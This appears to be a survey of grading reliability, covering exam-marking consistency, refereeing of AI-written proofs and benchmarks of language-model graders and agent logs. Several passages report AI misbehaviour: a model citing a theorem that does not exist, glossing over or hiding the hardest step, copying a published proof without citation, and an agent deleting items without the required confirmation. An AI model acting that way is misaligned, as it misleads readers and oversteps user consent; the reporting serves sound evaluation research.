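In England, examiners train on the same marking scheme before they start, and senior examiners check samples of their work, according to a newsletter from the exams regulator, Ofqual (2026). When examiners mark on screen, the exam boards also mix in answers that senior examiners have already marked. These *seeds* typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner can't tell which they are. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' *definitive mark* may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking.

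Ofqual used these checks to estimate how often a script gets the grade that the definitive marks would give it. It first reported the results in *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). Tes' *Markers disagree with ‘correct’ grades on half of English literature exam papers* summarised the report's averages as just over 50% for English literature, around 85% for physics and around 95% for French. In a November 2018 update, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer of 2017 and could now combine all the papers in a qualification. The probability of getting the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of getting that grade or a neighbouring one was above 0.95.

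These figures also depend on where the grade boundaries lie. Suppose each grade is 10 marks wide and examiners' marks vary around the definitive mark with a standard deviation of 3 marks. Under a normal distribution, which Rhead and colleagues also use, a script in the middle of a grade has a 0.90 probability of getting the definitive grade, but a script one mark above the lower boundary has a probability of only 0.63. Making every grade 20 marks wide would raise the probability for the script in the middle above 0.99 without any improvement in the marking.

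Errors also partly cancel when different examiners mark different parts. If three equal papers each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2% of the available marks, the standard deviation for the whole qualification is 2%/√3, or about 1.2%. A total over many small, separately marked questions can therefore be quite consistent even when the individual marks are not. On single questions worth six marks, Rhead and colleagues found that exact agreement in the international literature ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark from 87% to 98%. English exams did about as well or slightly better. (ProofBench's experts, at 87.5% within one point out of seven, were near the bottom of that second range.)

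A commentary on the 2018 figures, HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, treats the senior examiner's definitive mark as the right one. Rhead and colleagues are more cautious, because some answers have more than one legitimate mark. The boards' systems record only one, so nobody can calculate how often a script gets any legitimate mark. Rhead and colleagues expect the figure would be somewhat higher than for the definitive mark alone. The definitive mark may also be wrong, particularly where most examiners give a different one.

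Appeals follow the same principle. When a student asks for a review, exam boards should correct errors but not replace one legitimate mark with another, according to Ofqual (2019). The number of successful challenges is therefore a poor guide to how often a second examiner would have given a different grade. Tes reports that students challenged 4.6% of grades in 2025, down from 5.1% the year before. Sherwood writes in the magazine SecEd that Ofqual has published direct measures of examiner disagreement by subject only once, for 14 subjects, in November 2018.

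### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Anyone could try its first batch of ten problems for a week in February 2026, and mathematicians discussed the attempts on a message board. Nobody graded the attempts formally, and the organisers soon found that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet (Harvard Mathematics Department, *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*). OpenAI first said that at least five of its attempts were probably correct and later raised the number to six, but mathematicians found possible holes in at least one of those (The Sociable, *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*). The organisers also could not check whether people had helped the systems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

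The organisers ran the second batch themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). It had ten problems from different fields, each with a known proof of at most eight pages. Four systems got one attempt and 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were *harnesses*, programs that call such models many times and check their work, from academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus (ProofCouncil), UCLA (Moonshot) and Princeton (Momus). Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6, so there were 39 solutions.

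Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to referee them. Two or three read each solution, which carried an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger instead of the name of the system. They had no marking scheme. The organisers asked them to give most weight to correctness and to choose one of four verdicts:

- essentially flawless, with only stylistic objections
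- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix
- reject, for a strategy that is not clearly salvageable.

The editors read the reports and then gave each solution one verdict:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
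| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The first two verdicts count as a pass, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed.

Some referees asked the editors where one category ended and the next began. The editors replied that a solution with an error or gap should get minor revisions if the referee was so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the problem that nobody would need to check the fix, and major revisions otherwise. They added that a correct and comprehensible solution could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The test for errors and gaps is easier to apply than the word "minor" alone, but its result depends on the referee's confidence, so two competent referees who know different parts of the field may reach different verdicts.

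The referees seem to have agreed most of the time. The editors' summaries describe a shared recommendation for at least 21 solutions and an explicit split for two. Most of the other summaries include the referees' comments but not each referee's recommendation. Two referees who gave verdicts at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree about 35% of the time, so the large number of rejections doesn't explain the agreement. However, the referees could ask each other mathematical questions, which may have brought their verdicts closer. They also worked fast, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

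One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 flawless, and another asked for minor revisions, mainly to the wording. The editors chose minor revisions, which still counts as a pass, so the disagreement did not change the result.

The other split, over ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8, was harder to settle. The proof relied on a claim that it presented as known, but of the two works it cited for this claim, one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. Without that proof, they couldn't tell whether the strategy was salvageable. The editors rejected the solution.

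Refereeing without a scheme worked well for a complete proof that took an unexpected route. Problem 5 was to determine whether a certain randomly driven heat equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ProofCouncil proved that it can't, using a different approach from the human proof and establishing a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

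Partial solutions fared worse. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. ChatGPT cited a paper for a theorem equivalent to the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The graders rejected both answers, so the verdicts alone don't distinguish honest partial progress from an invented citation.

Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that AI solutions often worked through the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 spent a long time on easy material, then dealt with the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The detail on the easy material would raise a score based on the share of correct steps. In its solution to Problem 5, ChatGPT used a theorem that holds *almost everywhere* as if it held everywhere. Dropping "almost"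 hid the central difficulty, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

Problem 2 showed that a correct solution can still be poor scholarship. The problem is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, had already answered in a published paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and reused its labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Moonshot didn't cite it either, and ChatGPT cited it only as background for another part. The editors thought a journal would probably reject ProofCouncil's solution immediately for following the paper so closely without citing it. Under their rule the solution still got "minor revisions", which is reasonable as a grade of correctness but misleading if a reader takes it to mean "nearly publishable".

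In the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems, but only four of its solutions had adequate citations. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or admittedly partial one scored zero. This scale favors a partial solution like ProofCouncil's over an invented theorem like ChatGPT's.

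A solution passed if its average score was at least 0.5, but an average can hide disagreement between referees. If one referee gives 1 and the other gives 0, the solution passes. If they give 1 and −1, the average is 0, the same score a blank page gets.

### Choosing the better of two

Graders can also avoid scores altogether. In *comparative judgement*, they see two pieces of work and say only which is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this approach in 1927, on the grounds that people compare two things more reliably than they give a value to one. A program then combines many such choices into a scale, often using the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each piece *i* a strength *θ*ᵢ and assumes that:

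probability that *i* beats *j* = exp(*θ*ᵢ) / (exp(*θ*ᵢ) + exp(*θ*ⱼ))

Two pieces of equal strength each win half the time. If their strengths differ by 1, the stronger piece wins 73% of the time.

*JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise comparison with rubrics. Fifty-one lawyers graded responses to 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or redrafting a contract clause. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 was prompted to produce excellent, good and intermediate work on six dimensions, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, either scoring three responses with an expert-written rubric or choosing the better response in each of the three possible pairs.

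| | Rubric | Comparative judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

(In the first row, a tie between rubric scores counts as half.) Pooling judgements helps because individual errors tend to cancel. The lawyers made about 17 judgements for each pair of levels in each task. If each judgement had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time.

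Agreement between the lawyers was modest. Each lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the others 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The lawyers generally saw different responses at each level, which may have lowered the figure. The main results include no comparable figure for the rubrics, so the study shows a gain in recovering the intended order rather than a gain in agreement.

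Even that gain may be partly due to length, because the better responses were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 more pairs after reversing which response was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. If the same share applied to all the comparisons, only about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance would remain, close to the rubrics' 4. The rubrics' small advantage may also come partly from length. In legal work, though, a longer answer may be better because it covers more exceptions.

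The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to measuring the differences in quality that the prompts created. Two responses from different levels got the same score on about three-quarters of the criteria. If both responses made the points that the rubric required, but one analysed them in more depth, a lawyer could see the difference and have no criterion for recording it.

Another drawback of comparative judgement is that graders choose between responses without giving reasons. A rubric can show that a response lost points for a missing clause, but the writer of a low-ranked response can't tell from the ranking what to fix, and nobody can check which qualities the graders rewarded.

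The second is that a ranking has no fixed standard. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same number to every solution's strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't show whether the whole set is good or bad. In First Proof's second batch, all four solutions to Problem 4 failed and all four to Problem 7 passed. A ranking would still have put a failed solution first for Problem 4 and a passing one last for Problem 7. To set a pass mark, graders have to add something to the comparisons, such as sample solutions whose standard they have already agreed on.

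### Why experts disagree

Suppose one grader gives a proof 6 out of 7 and another gives it 4. The second may have found a gap that the first overlooked. If so, the first grader made a slip and will usually change the score as soon as someone points out the gap. A second reading can catch such slips, and seeds can identify examiners who make them often.

Two graders may both see a gap but disagree about whether it is minor. In that case the rule is vague, and the disagreement can be reduced by training, discussion or a sharper rule, such as the test that First Proof's editors gave their referees.

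The graders may also agree about the gap and the rule but value different things. One may care only whether the theorem is proved, while the other also cares whether the author credited the people who had the idea. More training won't show that either is mistaken. They can discuss it and reach a compromise, or someone in charge can decide, as the editors did when they ruled that a correct proof could not fail for bad citations alone. The graders can also score correctness and attribution separately and let the reader decide how much each matters.

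Sometimes the cause is instead that the graders don't know enough. The referees of Problem 8 had read the solution carefully, and neither a clearer rule nor shared values would have helped them prove the missing claim. They could discuss ideas for a proof, but they needed further mathematics to settle the matter.

Ofqual's figures give some idea of how much examiners still disagree after training. Exam boards trained and monitored examiners in every subject, yet the probability of receiving the definitive grade was 0.96 in one mathematics qualification and 0.52 in one that combined English language and literature. Rhead and colleagues attribute the gap to the questions. Mathematics papers consist mostly of questions that are worth a few marks and have an objectively correct answer, while examiners can legitimately differ about more subjective work. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation,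 since English examiners would have to be far more careless than mathematics examiners. The figures don't separate the effect of vague criteria from that of different ideas about what makes a good essay. They also cover only trained examiners, so they don't show how much training improves agreement.

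## How reliably language models grade proofs and written answers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. A model grader can be inconsistent, giving the same proof a 3 in one run and a 6 in the next, or consistently wrong, giving a 6 every time when the proof deserves a 3. Repeating the grading reveals only inconsistency. To find consistent errors, someone has to compare the model's marks with those of people who understand the work.

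### Five runs, almost the same marks

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives the same judgements when it grades the same answers again. The benchmark has 284 software tasks, each with a rubric of small criteria written by experts, and the grader answers yes or no to each criterion. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers to questions about code five times, which gave 510 judgements to compare across runs. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of them, and the average kappa between pairs of runs was 0.983.

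Agreement that high means that very few criteria were close calls. If the grader says yes to a criterion with probability *p*, the chance that five independent runs all agree is:

*p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵

This is 0.77 for *p* = 0.95 and 0.95 for *p* = 0.99. If all the criteria were equally clear, *p* would have to be about 0.998 (or 0.002) to give 99.2%. More likely, a handful were uncertain and the rest never changed.

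Small yes-or-no criteria help make grading more reliable because each has only one boundary between marks, while a scale from 0 to 7 has seven, so more answers fall close to one. As with exam grades, marks vary most for work near a boundary.

The instructions also leave little to the grader's judgment. The prompt for code changes tells the grader to check only whether the change does what the criterion describes, not whether that is desirable. Three experts reviewed each task, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

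An answer passes only if it meets every required criterion, so a single judgement that varies between runs can change whether it passes. At 99.2% consistency, about four of the 510 judgements varied, which could affect up to four of the 30 answers.

### What makes the marks change

A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from small rounding differences in the provider's computers, which can depend on which requests a machine processes together.

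Newer models vary too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a test in which three models marked a small sample of Thai bar-exam work three times at temperature 0. Agreement between a model's own runs was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. (The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa.)

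A benchmark's total can hide changes in the outcomes of individual prompts because those changes partly cancel. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the model judge of Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, with nothing altered. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed for 21.2% of the prompts. Instructions that put accuracy first changed the outcome for a further 6.7% of prompts, again with little effect on the total.

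Rewording a rubric can change how models grade, even when its meaning stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Paraphrasing the rubric left the models in nearly the same order of strictness in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed the order considerably in English (0.56).

Replacing the grader has a larger effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness shifted in every pair, once by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that switched graders between two year groups could mistake such a shift for a change in its students' writing. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so it never marked the English essays. Developers can detect many of these shifts by having each new version mark a fixed set of essays, and a set of 20 was enough to detect four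 of the five shifts.

Graders from different companies disagree more with each other than one grader does with itself. Raghavendra and colleagues compared models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 1,306 yes-or-no judgements and found kappas between 0.74 and 0.84. They advise developers to keep the grader's version fixed and to compare scores only when the same grader produced them.

### Consistent but wrong

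All 12 of Sunkavalli's graders had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. Yet on the Portuguese essays, the strictest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Averaging several runs doesn't remove such a bias. Suppose a grader's marks are too high by *b* on average and also vary randomly with standard deviation *σ*. The expected squared error of an average of *k* runs is:

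*b*² + *σ*²/*k*

More runs reduce only the second term. If *b* and *σ* are both one point, the typical error (the square root of this sum) falls from 1.41 points with one run to 1.03 with 16, and cannot fall below 1. Sunkavalli also found that repeated runs made scores steadier but no more accurate. Calibrating a grader on 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration can fix, but disagreements about individual essays remained.

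Some biases relate to how the work is presented. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models choosing the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves, but Qwen favoured one of the two positions on the page 69% of the time and Gemini 62.5% of the time. An unbiased grader would favour each position about 50% of the time.

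Accuracy on one kind of task may not carry over to another, either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 for agreement with human preferences between chatbot answers, but 20th on a set of questions with objectively correct answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 60 physics essays six times at temperature 0. Its rankings were much more similar to each other than to the human ranking, and their correlations with the human ranking ranged from −0.07 to 0.26.

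A low reliability figure can also make a good grader look poor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which a common reliability coefficient is 0.52. A grader that made no errors would get the same value on the same responses, because the coefficient depends largely on what is being graded.

### Olympiad solutions with planted errors

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* introduces Trojan-Bench (October 2026), which tests grading accuracy on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. The researchers started from correct solutions, chose a target mark at random for each one and planted errors that would lower the score to that mark under the marking scheme. The most common of the 71 errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18). Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in 200 more solutions for a synthetic companion set,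 but the main results use the 48 made by people.

Two experts gave exactly the same mark to 58% of the solutions. Their marks were within one point on 85% and within two points on 94%, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. The table compares some of the model graders with the human marks, using the average quadratic weighted kappa of single runs:

| Grader | With reference solution and marking scheme | With neither |
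|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning off | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Every model stayed below 0.70, a level that one guideline for automated scoring in education treats as acceptable, even when the researchers combined 16 runs. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest value was 0.53. Letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash reason before it answered made a large difference.

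The extra material made some graders worse, including Kimi K2.5. The researchers found that smaller models such as GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. Many graders were also too generous when they had the material: GPT-5 by about 1.0 point, Gemini 3 Pro by 1.4 and Kimi K2.5 by 1.9. This may be partly because the solutions being graded were edited copies of correct ones, so a grader that compares the two loosely will find that they mostly match. In ProofBench, where models had written the solutions, the same material made o3 less generous.

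Trojan-Bench therefore measures how well graders find a flaw in an otherwise good proof, which may differ from how well they judge a model's own failed attempt. It also has only 48 solutions. If quadratic weighted kappa varies about as much as an ordinary correlation, a value of 0.65 from that sample has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so the best graders' true kappa may be 0.70 or higher. The solutions come from only six problems, so they are not fully independent. The 20 models tested include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones.

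### Majority votes and the bandit method

The simplest way to combine 16 runs is to take the most common mark. In Trojan-Bench, when the models were given the reference solution and marking scheme, this raised quadratic weighted kappa by 5.5% on average, for example from 0.45 to about 0.47. The gain was small partly because the temperature was 0.1, so the runs were already similar.

Voting also can't correct a mistake that most runs share. Suppose a grader has to accept or reject a hard proof, and each run has an independent 40% chance of being right. A majority of 15 runs is then right only 21% of the time, because voting favours the verdict that single runs reach more often.

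The researchers' own method, MABGrader, makes the grader consider marks that it might never have proposed. It treats the choice of a mark as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates the fairness of each mark from 1 to 5. The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.
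3. In each later round, the program picks one mark for another rating. It chooses the mark with the highest value of

average rating + *c* × √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of the round and *n* is how many times the judge has already rated that mark. The second term favours marks with few ratings, and the researchers set *c* to 0.25. Suppose the judge first gives 4 out of 5 (0.75) to a mark of 4, 3 out of 5 (0.5) to a mark of 5, and less to all the others. If those ratings never change, the program picks the mark of 4 in rounds 9, 10 and 11. In round 12, the mark of 5 has the higher total, 1.06 against 1.03, so the judge reconsiders it. After 16 rounds, the program settles on the mark with the best support.

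The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for the four models tested this way. The first two columns use the prompt from ProofGrader, the design developed on ProofBench.

| Grader | One run | Majority of 16 | MABGrader, 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

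The researchers report an average relative gain of 26.4% over ProofGrader with voting across four graders, ranging from zero for the strongest grader to 39% for Qwen. No grader reached the experts' 0.76. Much of the improvement seems to come from less generous grading. On average, Gemini's marks went from 1.33 points too high to 0.34 too high, Kimi's from 2.21 too high to 0.20 too high, and Qwen's from 1.89 too high to 0.98 too low. Having to argue for the low marks may make the flaws harder to overlook. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't yet grade a proof of a new theorem.

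Another option is to have a panel of different models grade each proof. In an experiment in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three cheap models graded the 435 ProofBench solutions, of which experts had passed 94. Under a majority vote, the panel passed 98 solutions, 21 of them wrongly, and missed 17 good ones. When all three models had to agree, it passed only 62, 7 of them wrongly, but missed 39 good ones.

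### Leniency on university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on a much larger set of proofs, in which the errors were the solvers' own. Five models attempted 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the results. They scored each proof from 0 to 1 and passed those that scored at least 0.9, a threshold that allows a small oversight but no logical error. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

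The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, compared with 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Of the proofs the experts failed, Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%, DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0%, the lowest share of the seven models. This share, called the *leniency rate*, is more useful than the overall pass rate.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is only 4.5 points above the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. The experts failed 32.3% of the proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of those, or 12.8% of all proofs. It also failed 12.3% of the proofs the experts passed, or 8.3% of all proofs. Its verdict was therefore wrong on about one proof in five.

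The direction of the bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores about 0.15 below the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues think this is because the models marked proofs down for leaving out routine steps that specialists don't need written out. Correcting for generosity in every subject would therefore make the complex analysis scores less accurate.

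They also argue that graders reward proofs that look authoritative, but their own measurements show only a small effect. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to be more lenient when a proof was denser in LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so formatting would account for about 3% of the variation in leniency. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such link. The paper's stronger claim, that graders have a severe bias towards an authoritative writing style, comes from an earlier study by Stephan and colleagues.

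A stricter rubric hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts. Its correlation with their scores was 0.69 under a rubric for general correctness and 0.67 under one that also penalised advanced theorems used without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions have a limited effect on a grader. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the second rubric because the experts had used the first, so even a grader that followed the stricter rules perfectly would have disagreed with them on some proofs.

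### Whole rubrics and small items

SWE Atlas's stability seems to support the common advice to split a rubric into small items. But RAND, a research organisation, found that splitting usually made grades less accurate. In April 2026, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a model as a grader:

- give it the whole rubric in one prompt
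- have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- ask about each item on a list separately and add up the yeses
- have a model divide the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, then add the scores with weights
- let a program search for the prompt that works best on artificial examples.

Dev and colleagues used four benchmarks: school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers about biology techniques, and records of AI agents ordering DNA. They used weighted subcriteria for the first two and separate items for the others. The next table gives the average gap between the experts' scores and those of a larger and a smaller model, as a percentage of the scale.

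| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 14.8 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 10.5 | 13.1 |

Grading with the whole rubric worked better everywhere except on the biology answers, where GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did better with separate items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. Rubrics for these questions have up to 22 items, and Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance.

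RAND's headline reduction in error, 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from better grader models rather than from using a whole rubric, since the weaker models in that comparison also used one. The evidence against splitting the rubric comes from comparisons within one model, like those in the table. All the models are older ones that don't reason before answering, and each graded the work only once, so the study doesn't test repeated grading.

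That is one reason why the two studies don't conflict. SWE Atlas's 99.2% measures whether a grader repeats its answers, while RAND measured how far a grader's scores were from an expert's. Raghavendra and colleagues also checked accuracy and found a kappa of 0.88 between Opus 4.5 and people on 200 judgements. But they compared the answers to each criterion, which doesn't show whether the criteria together capture what makes a solution good.

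A grader can score narrow rubric items consistently and still miss that a proof is circular. Suppose a rubric asks whether the solver proves lemma A, proves lemma B and derives the theorem from the two. A solver proves A by assuming B, and proves B by assuming A. A grader that considers one item at a time may say yes to all three in every run. The solver would then get full marks, and the runs would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, although the solver hasn't proved the theorem. An expert who reads the whole proof would probably notice. The rubric's author could add an item about circular arguments, but it would cover only this fault, and the grader would have to read the whole proof to check it.

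Small errors can also add up. If a grader judges each of ten criteria correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges all ten correctly only about 82% of the time. When a solution has to meet every criterion, a good solution fails if the grader wrongly marks even one as unmet.

The two studies also used different kinds of items. Experts wrote and filtered SWE Atlas's criteria, most of which concern specific things that an answer or a piece of code either contains or lacks. For the essays and the harmful requests, RAND had a model split rubrics that describe overall quality into separate items. A persuasive essay is harder to divide this way, because the strength of one paragraph depends on what the others have established.

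Splitting a rubric into separate items can also reduce what examiners call the *halo effect*, which these comparisons don't measure. When a model scores several qualities at once, its general impression tends to influence all the scores. In Sunkavalli's test, asking for each score separately halved this effect. Separate items are therefore useful for telling a student or developer what went wrong, even where a whole rubric gives a better overall mark. To choose between them for a new task, a developer needs experts to mark a sample of complete answers, because rerunning either rubric would show only how consistent its marks are.

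## Grading the work logs of AI agents

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a calendar program that wrongly gives February 2100 a 29th day. The agent's trajectory is the log of that work: the request, the agent's messages, each tool call with its result, and the changes to the files.

Grading an agent's work log differs from grading a proof. The agent can work in many acceptable orders, such as reading the code before or after reproducing the error. Exploration and backtracking are also normal. A false lemma is a flaw in a proof, but opening a file that turns out not to contain the bug helps the agent narrow its search. The grader has to distinguish a reasonable search from aimless wandering, even though the same command can appear in both.

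A harmful action may also not show in the result. In one task from *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the user asks an agent to delete every to-do item with "Test" in its title. The agent must list the matching items and get confirmation before deleting them. An agent that deletes the right items without asking produces the same to-do list but scores zero for the task.

### ProcBench: a list of defects

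He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcBench*, look for 11 types of defect in the logs of coding agents:

| Category | Defects |
|---|---|
| Context management | Outdated material stays in the model's working text; standing instructions are too long; the agent loads and discards information too fast to use it |
| Tool use | The agent repeats a call although nothing has changed; it loops between the same calls; it never uses a step's result; the log keeps growing without progress |
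| Workflow | A component only passes work along; components depend on each other too heavily |
| Available tools | Similar tools have inconsistent inputs or outputs; the agent rarely finds a suitable tool |

The procedure has four stages:

1. A program converts the logs of different agents to a common format. Each event records, among other things, the text, the tool call, its result and the earlier step it depends on.
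2. A detector for each defect measures the evidence, such as how similar two calls are, and turns it into a score.
3. Exemption rules remove cases that only look like defects. For example, running the same tests again after an edit doesn't count as a repeated step.
4. A statistical model converts the evidence into a probability that the defect is present, which ProcBench reports as an error, a warning or nothing.

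The output is a scorecard that lists the defects, gives a quality score for each category, and separately scores how easily a person could follow, interrupt or reverse the agent's work.

The exemptions reintroduce judgement, because whether a repeat is justified depends on the task. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty with phone agents in *iOSWorld*. Their rule for detecting loops flagged three or more nearly identical actions in a row, so it also caught harmless repetition.

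To validate the detectors, He and colleagues had two annotators label 200 logs independently and a third person settle disagreements. The detectors did best on repeated steps (F1 0.85) and worst on overlooked tools (0.53). These scores cover all 200 logs, including 80 that the researchers had used to tune the thresholds, so the detectors may do somewhat worse on new logs. ProcBench's ranking of 11 systems nearly matched their ranking by success rate, so its main use is to show how systems with similar results differ.

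### ClawTrack: four scores for every turn

ClawTrack has 320 tasks in fields such as finance, law and travel, which agents carry out with simulated services like email and calendars. One grader assesses the result, and another assesses each turn, meaning one round of reasoning, action and response. For each turn, the process grader (Claude Opus 4.8) gets the task, the conversation up to that point and a rubric for that task. It returns four numbers between 0 and 1:

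- *g*, goal alignment: whether the turn pursues a sensible subgoal
- *e*, efficiency: whether it avoids wasted work
- *i*, information utilisation: whether it uses the evidence already available
- *v*, result verification: whether it checks intermediate results.

The score for the turn is:

*g* × (0.4*e* + 0.4*i* + 0.2*v*)

Multiplying by *g* means that a turn earns little if it pursues the wrong goal, even if it is executed well. The rubrics describe five levels for each dimension. In a task about reconciling sales records, an agent gets at least 0.8 for verification if it checks that the matches and exceptions add up to the total number of transactions. It gets 0.4 to 0.6 if it runs its code without inspecting the output.

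In one log, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a paper about a university experiment and calculate the volume of a fish bag. It took six turns:

| Turn | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the experiment | 0.860 |
| 2 | Opened a relevant page but extracted only part of the information | 0.630 |
| 3 | Opened an irrelevant page | 0.066 |
| 4 | Opened the right source | 0.738 |
| 5 | Compared other sources | 0.738 |
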